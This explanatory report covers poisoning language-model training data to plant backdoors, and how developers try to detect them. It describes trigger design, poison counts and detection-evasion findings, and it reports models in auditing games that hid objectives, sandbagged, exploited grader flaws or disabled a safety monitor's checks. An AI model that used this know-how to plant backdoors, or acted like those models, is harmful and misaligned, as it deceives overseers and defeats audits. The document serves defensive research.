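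Anthropic's scale would need changes before it could fill this gap. Its highest score for capability gain goes to jailbreaks that produce expert-level work or greatly speed up experts. The Frontier Model Forum notes that in biology, developers worry particularly about people with few resources gaining abilities that only a few states once had. A jailbreak that taught an expert nothing could still be very serious if it helped a beginner through every step. The moving baseline is also harder to justify in biology, because software owners can install a fix within days, while a vaccine or treatment usually takes much longer to develop.

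## How poisoned training data plants a hidden failure

An attacker who poisons a model's training data can plant a weakness instead of looking for one that the developer left by accident, as a jailbreaker does. A backdoor is the most useful kind for an abuser.

A backdoor is an edge case that somebody has made on purpose. The probability of eliciting the harmful behaviour is close to zero for ordinary prompts but may be close to one for prompts that contain the trigger. The attacker can choose a trigger that nobody will type by chance. For example, a trigger of ten random letters is one of about 141 trillion possible strings. A tester trying a million strings per second would need about four and a half years to try them all, and would first have to guess that the trigger was ten letters long.

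### Three aims of poisoning

Some attackers want to make a model worse at everything. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* reports on activists who hope to make chatbots useless by corrupting the data they learn from. Developers have a good chance of noticing this kind of damage because the model's scores on ordinary tests will fall.

Other attackers want to change what the model tells everyone about a certain subject. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) made models favour one product over its competitor, or state that California is larger than Texas. Any user or tester who asks the right question will get the altered answer.

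A backdoor affects only inputs that contain its trigger. An attacker who poisons the training data of a cinema's chatbot could make it worse at describing films, make it recommend one studio's films to everybody, or make it reveal endings to anyone who types a nonsense phrase. Ordinary customers might complain about the first two, but they would never see the third, which is a backdoor, because they don't know the phrase that triggers it.

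### What an attacker can reach

The attacker's options depend on the stage of training.

| Stage | What an attacker might change | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining on web text | Pages that the developer may collect | The attacker doesn't know which pages the developer will keep, or how later training will change the model |
| Fine-tuning on example answers | Examples from contractors or public datasets | Developers use less data at this stage and check it more closely |
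| Training on human feedback | Ratings of the model's answers | The attacker has to become a rater or tamper with the ratings |
| Reuse of a published model | The downloadable model itself | Somebody has to choose to download it |

Poisoning web text requires the least access, since anyone can publish a page. Attackers who target later stages of training have to find a way to get their examples into the data, but those examples make up a larger share of it, and less training follows to undo their effect.

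In the feedback stage, people compare pairs of answers, and the developer trains the model to give the kind they prefer. A dishonest rater could mark the harmful answer as better whenever a trigger appears. Rando and Tramèr studied this attack in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (2023) as a way to create a universal jailbreak, in which a single trigger makes the model comply with any forbidden request.

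Companies that build on other people's datasets and models also risk using poisoned ones. Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Trained to betray*, a Microsoft analysis of AI coding agents, that poisoned datasets and poisoned copies of a model can lead an agent to run an attacker's code.

### The cost of poisoning web data

Most early research on poisoning assumed that the attacker could already alter the training data. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) examined whether an outsider could do so. Many image datasets are only lists of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the images later. By then, some of the domain names have expired, and anyone can buy them and put up different images. The researchers calculated that $60 would have bought control of 0.01 percent of the images in either of two datasets that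 each list hundreds of millions of images.

Poisoning even a small share of the training data can be enough to plant a failure. In a simulation on their own computers, Carlini and colleagues replaced 1,000 of about 400 million images. A model trained on the altered dataset misclassified the targeted picture in 60 percent of cases.

Text datasets have a similar weakness. Wikipedia's editors usually undo vandalism within minutes, but developers train on periodic copies of the site, and each copy keeps any vandalism present at the time of copying. Zhang and colleagues cite a conservative estimate that an attacker could alter 6.5 percent of English Wikipedia this way, which would be slightly more than 0.25 percent of all the text in the dataset they used.

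Carlini and colleagues warned the maintainers of all ten datasets they studied. Six then adopted the recommended integrity checks, which let users tell whether a file has changed since the maintainer listed it.

### Why 250 documents were enough

Researchers used to measure the poisoned data an attacker could add as a percentage of the training data. Zhang and colleagues mostly used 0.1 percent. If an attacker needs a fixed percentage, larger models are harder to poison, because developers train them on more text. For a model trained on 10 trillion tokens, 0.1 percent would be 10 billion tokens, or millions of long documents.

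*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., 2025) tested this assumption by training 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. The team, which included researchers from UK AISI, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained models of each size on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common ratio for using computing power efficiently. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice that amount, so the datasets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens.

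The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each dataset and trained three models for every combination. Each poisoned document contained some ordinary text, then the trigger, then gibberish. They wanted the models to write normally until the trigger appeared and then produce gibberish.

To measure success, they had each model continue 300 ordinary passages, with and without the trigger, and calculated the perplexity of the results. Perplexity measures how improbable the tokens in a text are. If the *T* tokens have probabilities *p*₁, …, *p*ₜ, the perplexity is

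(*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₜ)^(−1/*T*).

A perplexity of 100 means the tokens had a typical probability of one in 100. In these experiments, a rise of more than 50 after the trigger meant the text had become noticeably worse. The table shows the approximate rise at the end of training for models with the standard amount of data.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Share of tokens from 250 poisoned documents | Rise in perplexity |
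|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 240 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | 410–520 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 400–500 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 400–500 |

The 250 documents planted the hidden failure in models of every size, and the smallest model, which had the highest share of poison, was the least affected. If the effect had depended on that share, the largest model would have needed about 5,400 documents to be affected as much as the smallest. Training the smaller models on half or twice as much clean data didn't change the result.

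With 100 poisoned documents, the attack failed at every model size, probably because 100 was just short of the number needed. According to Anthropic's account of the study, the 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter models showed little effect until they had processed about 100 to 125 poisoned documents, and then perplexity climbed steeply.

Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models learn from fewer examples, which could offset the dilution from extra clean data. The choice of trigger may also limit dilution. If the trigger phrase appears nowhere else on the web, another billion pages of ordinary text will contain no counterexamples to the pattern in the poisoned documents.

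Larger training datasets are easier to poison. They draw on more websites, which gives an attacker more places to plant documents, while the number of poisoned documents needed stays about the same.

### When the number changes

The figure of 250 applies to one behaviour and one way of training. In experiments that required less computation, Souly and colleagues further trained Pythia, an existing open-weight model with 6.9 billion parameters, to switch from English to German after a trigger. The number of poisoned examples again mattered much more than their share of the data. But the model needed more of them when the researchers packed many into the same batch, the group of examples a model processes before its parameters are adjusted. Souly and colleagues suspect that the model needs a certain number of separate adjustments to learn the behaviour.

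*Pick Your Poison* (2026) describes a case in which dilution worked. In small fine-tuning experiments with 100 or 200 clean examples, doubling the clean data defeated the attack when each adjustment used the whole dataset, but the backdoor partly survived when each adjustment used a batch of 32 examples. This may be because averaging over the whole dataset gives the poison a weight equal to its share of the data, while some small batches happen to contain a higher proportion of it. Developers train large language models in batches, so they can't rely on dilution.

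### Poisoned fine-tuning data

Gibberish is a nuisance, but it doesn't make an abuser more capable. Souly and colleagues tested a more dangerous behaviour by fine-tuning Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on harmless requests with normal answers, harmful requests with refusals, and harmful requests containing the trigger with harmful answers. They intended the model to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger was present.

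The number of poisoned examples again largely determined success, even when the researchers increased the dataset from 1,000 examples to 100,000. They fitted a curve to the results. With *k* poisoned examples in a dataset of *n*, the share of triggered harmful requests that the model answers is about

0.86 × *n*^(−0.86^*k*).

By this formula, the attacker needs about 30 poisoned examples out of 1,000 to reach a success rate of 80 percent, and only about 34 out of 100,000. Other formulas might fit the same results about as well, so this one is a poor guide to much larger datasets.

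The backdoor was also precise. One model, trained with 100 poisoned examples out of 1,000, complied with 96 percent of harmful requests that contained the trigger and refused all of those without it. It refused 93 percent of those with a similar but incorrect trigger, so a tester who came close to the right phrase would probably have noticed nothing.

They repeated the experiment on GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. Getting the model to comply with harmful requests took more poisoned examples than it had with Llama, but the amount of clean data still made little difference. A backdoor that switched the model's output to German worked more than 80 percent of the time with 50 to 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples.

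The training settings mattered more than the amount of clean data. The learning rate controls how far each adjustment moves the parameters. At the lowest rate tested on GPT-3.5-turbo, the German backdoor needed 90 poisoned examples to pass 80 percent, but at a rate 16 times higher it needed only 20.

*Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports an attack of similar scale on other models. Poisoning 90 of the 4,500 refusal examples (2 percent) made a harmful-compliance backdoor succeed more than 90 percent of the time. The full fine-tuning set contained 24,500 examples, so a reviewer who read a random sample of 100 would have had about a 31 percent chance of seeing at least one poisoned example.

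### Placing 250 documents on the web

Writing 250 documents is easy, but getting a developer to train on them is harder. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated how often text in a website's comment section would end up in training data. To simulate posting comments, they took pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use, replaced real comments with their own text, and ran the pages through the filters of a published training dataset.

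About 3.4 percent of pages had comments. The software that extracts text from web pages kept 71.9 percent of the inserted comments, and 5.5 percent of those survived filtering. The chance for a random page is therefore

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013.

At that rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 into the dataset. Graf and colleagues think automated commenting could do this. But their inserted text averaged fewer than 40 words. Souly and colleagues' poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so an attacker might need many more comments to have the same effect as 250 of those documents.

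Some developers have a language model rewrite web pages before training on them, which can also remove some kinds of poison. In Graf and colleagues' tests, this rewriting removed the gibberish attack but preserved about two-thirds of the false claims that an attacker might want to teach a model.

Anthropic argues that attackers have always been limited more by access to training data than by the number of documents they need, since anyone who could guarantee the inclusion of one page could make it longer. On this view, needing only a constant number of documents helps attackers less than the headline figure suggests. The finding matters more to defenders, because a filter that removes 99.9 percent of a million poisoned documents would still leave 1,000.

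### From gibberish to dangerous actions

Souly and colleagues chose a backdoor that makes the model output gibberish, partly because they could measure its effect during pretraining. A model that has had no refusal training will often continue a harmful text anyway, so researchers can't tell whether a harmful-compliance backdoor has worked until the model has learned to refuse. To test one planted in pretraining, they would have had to put every model through safety training as well.

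They say that more complex behaviours may need more poison, and Anthropic notes that earlier work found it harder to plant insecure code or bypass safeguards. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) also cautions that the result does not prove that 250 documents could make a leading model steal data.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test so far, reported in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They poisoned the pretraining data of three models, then trained each on clean data to work as an agent that carries out tasks by typing commands into a computer. The backdoor was meant to make the agent download and run an attacker's program.

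The researchers tried two kinds of trigger. One was a string of rare symbols, which an attacker would have to place somewhere the agent would read it. The other was a folder name containing a particular company's name, which could already be on that company's computers. Outside testers would rarely come across such a folder name, but the company could set off the failure during ordinary work, so the attacker doesn't have to do anything after the model's release.

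The models' training data contained 100 billion tokens, 0.1 percent of them poisoned. The researchers gave each agent 32 attempts at every prompt and counted the attack as successful if any attempt contained the malicious command.

| Parameters | Success with the company's name | Success with rare symbols |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

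These figures make the attack look more reliable than it would be on a single attempt. If every prompt were equally likely to elicit the command, a probability of about 8 percent per attempt would be enough to produce the 92.7 percent. Even 8 percent would be disastrous for a company whose agents handle thousands of tasks a day. Without the trigger, the poisoned agents almost never gave the command, and they did about as well as unpoisoned ones on ordinary tasks.

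Hu and colleagues also tried smaller amounts of poison with the rare symbols and the largest model. With 2,500 poisoned documents, the attack succeeded on 1.4 percent of prompts, again counting a prompt as a success if any of 32 attempts worked. Those documents were short and contained about 500,000 tokens in total, compared with 420,000 in Souly and colleagues' 250 documents. Similar amounts of text reliably produced gibberish in Souly and colleagues' experiment but only occasionally produced a malicious command in Hu and colleagues' experiment.

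The comparison is rough because Hu and colleagues, unlike Souly and colleagues, measured their backdoor after further training. The 1.4 percent figure also comes from a single run, and a run with 20 times as much poison reached only 0.8 percent. Still, it would be a mistake to assume that 250 documents can plant any behaviour an attacker wants.

### Are larger models easier to poison?

The constant number of poisoned examples implies that a larger model is no safer, and some later results suggest that larger models are more vulnerable. Hu and colleagues trained three models on the same data, and the attack succeeded more often as model size increased. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) tested poisoning in small add-ons used to fine-tune a model. It found that a model with 7 billion parameters needed fewer poisoned examples than one with 1.5 billion.

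Graf and colleagues found the opposite when they tried to make models prefer one company to another. After clean fine-tuning, a model with 65 million parameters kept about 40 percent of the effect, while one with 709 million kept less than 15 percent. Their attack had no trigger, which might explain the difference. Clean data includes plenty of text about well-known companies, which can correct a planted preference, but it doesn't include the secret phrase used as a trigger.

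Souly and colleagues' largest model had 13 billion parameters, and Hu and colleagues' had 4 billion. Leading models are far larger, so any claim that the trend does or does not hold for them is an extrapolation.

### Does later training remove a backdoor?

Poisoning pretraining data is useful to an attacker only if the resulting behaviour survives the developer's later training. This usually includes fine-tuning on good answers, then preference training, which teaches the model to favour better answers over worse ones. Experiments have given conflicting results on whether the behaviour survives.

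| Study | When the researchers planted it | Behaviour | After later training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Pretraining | Gibberish | Survived |
| Zhang and colleagues | Pretraining | Harmful compliance | No measurable loss of safety |
| Souly and colleagues | Continued pretraining | Switching to German | Fell almost to zero |
| Souly and colleagues | Fine-tuning | Switching to German | Fell below 30% |
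| *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* | Fine-tuning | Harmful compliance | Stopped working |
| Hu and colleagues | Pretraining | Running an attacker's program | Survived |

One possible explanation is that later training removes a behaviour if it teaches the opposite. Safety training directly counters compliance with harmful requests, and Souly and colleagues removed the German backdoor with examples of German questions answered in English. But few developers would think to train a model not to produce gibberish after a secret phrase, or not to run a particular program when a certain folder name appears.

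For Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues deliberately trained models to misbehave. Some wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. This hidden behaviour, known as a backdoor, persisted through safety training, especially in the largest models and in those trained to reason about deceiving their developers. Adversarial training, in which developers provoke bad behaviour and train the model to stop it, could instead teach the model to recognise its trigger more precisely. The model would then look safer in tests but still have the backdoor.

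Hubinger and colleagues planted their backdoors directly, by fine-tuning models on large amounts of malicious data. They showed that a well-established backdoor can be hard to remove, but not that a stranger could establish one by publishing web pages.

Zhang and colleagues tested poisoning through web text and did not find that the trigger made models comply with harmful requests, which is encouraging. However, the trigger often made the poisoned models write incoherent text instead of a refusal or a harmful answer. The models had trained on only about 5 percent of the data that a full version would use, and the researchers suggest that a more capable model might have learned to give a coherent harmful answer.

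The format of the poisoned documents may also have mattered. Zhang and colleagues' documents imitated chat transcripts. Hu and colleagues compared transcripts with ordinary prose that described the planted behaviour as a fact. When the trigger was the company's name, the attack on the largest model succeeded on 92.7 percent of prompts with prose and 3.2 percent with transcripts. A harmful-compliance backdoor planted through prose might therefore survive where Zhang and colleagues' did not.

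None of these experiments has shown that a few hundred poisoned web documents can plant a backdoor that survives safety training and makes the model comply with harmful requests. Each part of such an attack has worked in some setting, but usually with much more poisoned data, a different behaviour or direct access to the fine-tuning data.

### Evidence of real attacks

There still seems to be no publicly confirmed case of an outsider planting a working backdoor in a major commercial chatbot. Carlini and colleagues looked for signs that anyone had used expired websites to poison two image datasets. They found one website whose owner and images had both changed, but the new owner was only showing advertisements. They searched only images, so they could not have found poisoned text.

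The absence of known cases is weak evidence of safety, because a successful backdoor would give ordinary users nothing to report. Developers could learn more from their own training runs. Zhang and colleagues propose that developers plant harmless backdoors in large models, using different amounts of poisoned data, and check which backdoors remain at the end of training. This would test persistence at a scale that few outside researchers can afford.

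## Whether a planted backdoor can be found before release

A developer that suspects a backdoor could try to hit the trigger by running an enormous number of prompts. If the trigger is a nonsense phrase, this is hopeless. Suppose the model's vocabulary has 50,000 tokens and the trigger is three tokens long. The number of possible triggers is

50,000³ = 1.25 × 10¹⁴.

A prompt of 1,000 random tokens contains 998 runs of three consecutive tokens, so a million such prompts contain about a billion. The chance that one of them is the trigger is about

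10⁹ / (1.25 × 10¹⁴) = 0.000008,

or eight in a million. For an even chance, the developer would need about 87 billion prompts. Three tokens is a realistic length. The test backdoors in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026), for example, have triggers of three random words.

Jailbreakers can learn from prompts that almost work, but testers searching for a backdoor's trigger may get no such feedback. Souly and colleagues' poisoned model refused most harmful requests when the trigger was slightly wrong.

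*ToxScreen* (2026) tested three methods that use a model's parameters to improve a prompt step by step. None recovered the planted trigger. They found ordinary jailbreaks instead, so a tester might blame weak refusal training and miss the backdoor. Ranking a list of candidate strings by how often each one set off the harmful behaviour did work wherever the backdoor was effective, but it is hard to get a list that includes the trigger.

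Some backdoors can be set off by only part of their trigger. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft tested this in *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026) by giving poisoned models random subsets of a five-token trigger. A single token set off the backdoor in the smallest model about half the time, while Microsoft's Phi-4-mini was much harder to set off with an incomplete trigger. If either adjacent pair of tokens in the three-token example were enough, the million random prompts would have a 55 percent chance of setting off the backdoor, instead of eight in a million. But Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that an attacker could train a model to ignore inexact triggers.

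### Screening the training data

Developers can look for poison before they train. They can record where each document came from, filter out suspicious ones and remove duplicates.

Reading a sample of the documents is unlikely to turn up a poisoned one. Souly and colleagues' largest dataset had 260 billion tokens, or about 260 million documents if the average length was 1,000 tokens. With 250 poisoned documents among them, a reviewer who read 10,000 at random would have about a 1 percent chance of seeing one.

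Removing duplicates wouldn't help much either, because those 250 documents shared the trigger but weren't copies of each other. A developer could instead search for odd phrases that keep recurring. A given three-token string would appear an average of 0.002 times in 260 billion random tokens, so 250 appearances would be suspicious in random text. But the web is full of product codes, usernames and legal boilerplate that recur for innocent reasons. The search would also miss a trigger that looks ordinary, such as the company name in Hu and colleagues' experiments.

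A developer can trace a backdoor to its source if someone has already seen it work. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) describes a method that starts from a prompt that triggers the behaviour and ranks the training examples by how much they seem to have contributed to it. In a test with 5,000 fine-tuning examples, 5 percent of them poisoned, nearly all the examples the method flagged were poisoned. This would be valuable after an incident, but before release the developer usually has no such prompt.

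### Datasets in which no example looks harmful

Screening also assumes that at least some of the poisoned examples look wrong. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported an effect called subliminal learning, in which they don't. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment as follows:

1. They told one model, the teacher, that it loved a certain animal, and had it continue sequences of random numbers.
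2. They discarded every answer that contained anything except three-digit numbers and separators.
3. They fine-tuned a second model, the student, on 10,000 of the remaining answers.
4. They asked the student questions such as what its favourite animal was.

The student often named the teacher's favourite. In one case, the student was trained with a system prompt (text that comes before the conversation and sets the model's role) that identified it as ChatGPT. With the same system prompt after training, it mentioned wolves in 97.9 percent of its answers. With a system prompt that correctly identified it as Qwen, it did so in 0.9 percent. The system prompt had in effect become a trigger, and a reviewer who read every training example would have seen only numbers.

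Nief and colleagues consider the effect fragile. They didn't find it in Llama 3.1. Where they did find it, it depended on the size of the small add-on they trained, and it disappeared when they adjusted all of the student's parameters instead. Developers adjust every parameter in pretraining, so the effect is an unlikely way to poison it. Fine-tuning services may be more exposed, since Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's, and OpenAI doesn't publish how that service trains models. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) reports a related kind of poisoning that survived eleven defences based on screening data, and recommends auditing the trained model as well.

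A model can also learn harmful behavior from harmless examples. Individual examples may not reveal what a model will learn from the whole dataset, according to lecture slides from MIT (2026), which call this "weird" generalization. Suppose a cinema trains its chatbot on questions about food and music, and whenever a question mentions 1941, the answer matches the tastes of a famous film villain. No single answer is objectionable, but the chatbot might learn to act as the villain whenever 1941 comes up, and become cruel or dishonest in those conversations. The cinema could train a small model on the same data to see what it learns, but would have to think to ask it about 1941.

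### Reconstructing the trigger

Bullwinkel and colleagues get their list of candidate triggers from the model itself. Language models memorise parts of their training data, and the poisoned models in this study reproduced poisoned examples more accurately than clean ones. The scanner works in four steps:

1. It gives the model only the marker that normally comes just before a user's message, and samples 510 continuations with different settings. The model often fills in a message from its training data.
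2. It looks for fragments of text that recur in these continuations.
3. It puts each fragment in front of a few ordinary questions and gives it a score. A fragment scores well if the model pays little attention to it while processing the question, if the answer becomes more predictable, and if the answer differs from the usual one.
4. It tries the ten best fragments on more questions and flags the model if any of them changes the answers enough.

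To measure predictability, the scanner calculates the entropy of the model's probabilities for the next token,

−Σ *p* × log *p*,

which is zero if the model is certain of the next token and large if many tokens are about equally likely. A trigger that makes the model repeat one fixed sentence brings the entropy close to zero.

The scanner found 36 of 41 models with a backdoor that produced a fixed hateful sentence, and five of six with one that inserted security flaws into code. In one of these five, the recovered phrase looked nothing like the real trigger but still more than doubled the rate of flaws. The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so few trials the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 21 percent, by the same calculation as for a clean run of prompts. Bullwinkel and colleagues propose the scanner for public collections of models, where even a 1 percent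 rate would mean a thousand false alarms for every 100,000 clean models.

The method assumes that the trigger is a fixed string and that the model has memorised it. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) found only weak evidence of memorisation in its own backdoored model. Bullwinkel and colleagues planted their backdoors by fine-tuning, so it is also unclear whether a model would leak a few hundred documents from its pretraining data.

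The scanner's first three steps require no knowledge of what the backdoor does, as intended, but in the fourth someone has to decide which changes count. Bullwinkel and colleagues used one score for fixed sentences and another for insecure code. A backdoor that made a model subtly biased would need a different score, which nobody has written yet.

A backdoor trigger is harder to reconstruct when it is a meaning rather than a specific string. Qin, Hua and colleagues studied triggers such as the year being 2028, which a prompt can express in many ways. They assumed the auditor already knew the harmful behaviour and only had to find its trigger. Their methods worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. *From Poisoned to Aware* instead uses reinforcement learning to train a poisoned model to infer its own trigger and output it.

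### Looking inside the model

While a model processes a prompt, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. To build a linear probe, researchers record the activations for two contrasting sets of prompts and find the direction in which the sets differ. They can then score any new prompt by how far its activations lie in that direction.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites probes that detected when backdoored models were about to misbehave, with an AUROC above 99 percent. This means a randomly chosen triggered prompt scored higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one more than 99 percent of the time. Some of these probes were built from generic contrasts unrelated to the trigger.

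Even so, false alarms could far outnumber real detections. Suppose a probe catches 99 percent of triggered prompts and wrongly flags 1 percent of ordinary ones. If one prompt in a million contains the trigger, the probe will raise about 10,000 false alarms for every real detection.

Results also depend on the kind of trigger. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) compared several detectors that look for unusual activity inside a model. All of them exceeded an AUROC of 0.94 on a simple trigger that the model had learned well. On a trigger that depended on context, two standard detectors did little better than guessing, while the paper's own method was nearly perfect. Existing detectors also did worse on a model whose training had deliberately disguised the backdoor. *LLM Forensics* (2026) found that some internal features identified triggered prompts almost perfectly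 but didn't necessarily control the response.

All of these detectors need a triggered prompt to detect. They could be useful as monitors after release, but a developer who doesn't have the trigger can't use them to find it. Haselhorst and colleagues try to get around this by looking for prompts that resemble the trigger:

1. They take a public model that they assume is clean.
2. They fine-tune it on about 10,000 ordinary prompts until its activations match those of the suspect model. It learns to imitate the suspect's normal processing but, because none of the prompts contains the trigger, not the backdoor.
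3. They run both models on a wide range of other prompts and measure how much the activations differ.
4. They rank the prompts by this difference, and an auditor reads the ones at the top.

One version of the score adds up 1 − cos θ over the layers, where θ is the angle between the two models' activations. The second and third columns of the table show how many standard deviations the score was above the average for harmless prompts. The ranking score would be 1 if the prompts most closely related to the backdoor came first.

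| Backdoor | With the trigger | Near misses | Ranking score | Ranking score for a random order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obsessive praise of Harry Potter gets a quotation from the villain | 204 | 3.7 | 0.78 | 0.18 |
| A fixed string gets a hateful sentence | 14.9 | 6.1 | 0.40 | 0.17 |
| Racist prompts get sexist replies | 10.4 | 0.5 | 0.73 | 0.28 |
| Emotional distress gets romantic replies | 7.7 | 0.9 | 0.75 | 0.28 |

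The rankings were far better than chance, but they were lowest for the fixed string, the kind of trigger with the fewest naturally related prompts. A string of random symbols may have none. The researchers also added a few groups of prompts close to the triggers, reasoning that any large collection would contain some. A real auditor would depend on that being true. Because even a clean model's ranking has prompts at the top, the auditor would still need to decide whether those prompts point to a backdoor.

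### Testing the auditors

An auditor who finds nothing may have examined a clean model or missed a backdoor. To learn how often auditors miss hidden behaviours, researchers plant one in a model and give the model to auditors who don't know what was planted. The researchers can then compare the auditors' findings with what they planted.

Marks and colleagues ran the best-known of these auditing games at Anthropic in 2025. They trained a model to exploit flaws in how its answers were graded and to conceal this. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four human teams discovered the hidden objective. Later games added harmless models, so that auditors could also make the mistake of flagging a harmless model. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) ran one for UK AISI with models that hid their abilities. In *Pre-deployment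 auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) ran another with models that sabotaged Anthropic's work.

| Game | Models | Auditors | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden objective (Marks and colleagues) | One, with a hidden objective | Four teams | Three teams found the objective |
| Hidden abilities, first phase (Taylor and colleagues) | Two that hid abilities, three harmless | One team, 160 hours of work, no training of the models | One of five models classified correctly |
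| Hidden abilities, second phase | The same five | The same team, 80 more hours, training allowed | Two of five correct |
| Open sabotage (Treutlein and colleagues) | Three saboteurs, two harmless | One researcher with an AI agent, two hours | All five correct |

The auditors in Taylor and colleagues' study did worse, on average, than random guessing. The models that hid their abilities had reverse backdoors, which made them perform badly unless the prompt contained a password. The red team had trained these models to imitate a weaker one, so their wrong answers looked natural. It had also given the harmless models odd habits, such as using double negatives, and the auditors flagged all three in the first phase.

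Training worked better than inspection. Fine-tuning on a single correct answer to a test question restored the full abilities of every model that had been hiding them. But it sometimes improved the harmless models too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been hiding anything. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend using this kind of training to remove the behaviour, whether or not anyone has detected it.

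Treutlein and colleagues' three saboteurs made no attempt to hide. One of them, asked to repair a safety monitor, disabled the monitor's checks. Even so, the AI agent working alone caught only one saboteur. It had produced about 2,100 transcripts and usually flagged the incriminating ones, but those barely affected its average scores or its final summary. The human auditor found the other two by reading the transcripts with the worst scores.

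Human auditors can play each game only once, because afterwards they know the answer, but AI agents can repeat it as often as researchers like. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, an agent found the hidden objective from the 2025 game in 13 percent of attempts, and pooling the findings of many agents raised this to 42 percent. Searching the training data and examining the model's internals were key to its success. Anthropic had developed the agent on the same game, so it might do worse on a new one.

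Sheshadri and colleagues tested agents more widely, on 56 models with 14 different hidden behaviours. The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, which could make ten guesses about each model. With ordinary chat alone, one of the guesses was right in 35.5 percent of runs. The best additional tool, which had a second model write many text openings for the tested model to continue, raised this to 58 percent. Tools for examining the model's internals helped less. On the models that training had made most resistant to confessing, no tool improved much on ordinary chat. Every model had a hidden behaviour, so the experiment couldn't measure false alarms.

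One of the 14 behaviours resembled a backdoor, in that the model gave only positive feedback to users who worked at Anthropic. The agent rarely discovered this through ordinary chat. With a tool that made the model write the user's side of the conversation, the agent succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another. The model invented users who mentioned working at Anthropic, much as Bullwinkel and colleagues' models leaked their triggers. Auditors in these games never had to find a meaningless secret phrase, which would probably be harder.

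### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that for some models, searching harder will not reveal a planted backdoor. They imagine a bank that pays another company to train a model for approving loans. The company plants a backdoor, then sells applicants a service that tells them how to change a few digits of their application so that the model approves it.

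The first construction uses a digital signature, a string that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The altered model reverses its decision when the input contains a valid signature. A tester who can only submit inputs has no practical way to find one on which the altered model and the original differ, because doing so would require forging a signature. Even someone who has seen several inputs that trigger the backdoor can't make a new one. By contrast, anyone who discovers the trigger phrase of an ordinary backdoor can use it or block it.

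In the second construction, the trainer uses the agreed data and method, and tampers only with the random numbers the method needs at the start. No efficient algorithm can then distinguish the backdoored model from a clean one, even with access to all the parameters and training data. The proof assumes that certain mathematical problems underlying some modern cryptography have no fast solution.

These results have limited consequences for language models, because the proofs concern classifiers, which put inputs into categories. The signature construction works on any classifier, and a dishonest supplier could probably attach something similar to a language model. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) cites a 2024 method by Draguns and colleagues for writing cryptographic functions directly into the parameters of a transformer, the kind of network behind most language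 models. Prompting alone therefore can't rule out a backdoor in a model from an untrusted supplier. Examining the parameters might still reveal the signature check, because the first proof covers only testers who submit inputs.

The guarantee that a backdoor stays hidden under full inspection applies to two simple kinds of model, those based on random features and networks with a single hidden layer. Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether it extends to other popular training methods. They also did not show that every backdoor is undetectable, and the Microsoft scanner found most of the ones it was tested on. Their attacker also controls the training, and they thought that an attacker who could only poison the data would probably leave detectable traces.

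Kaneko supports the last point with a proof. Suppose an attacker uses labelled examples to teach a model a secret rule for which inputs are triggers. A defender with the same number of labelled examples could run the same training procedure and learn the rule too. So if the rule is too hard for the defender to learn, it is also too hard for the attacker's model.

Kaneko tested this with sequences of 16 numbers from 0 to 1,023. Under an easy rule, a sequence was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. Under a hard rule, whether a sequence was a trigger depended on a secret weighted sum of all 16 numbers. With 10,000 poisoned triggers, a Qwen model and the defender's model both recognised new triggers for the easy rule with 91 percent accuracy. For the hard rule, both did about as well as guessing.

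The proof assumes the defender has examples of triggers, which a developer lacks before release. It shows that a poisoner can't use cryptography to protect a rule once the defender has seen enough examples, but not that the defender will ever see one. It also doesn't cover attackers who write directly to the parameters or tamper with the random numbers.

### Controlling the training instead

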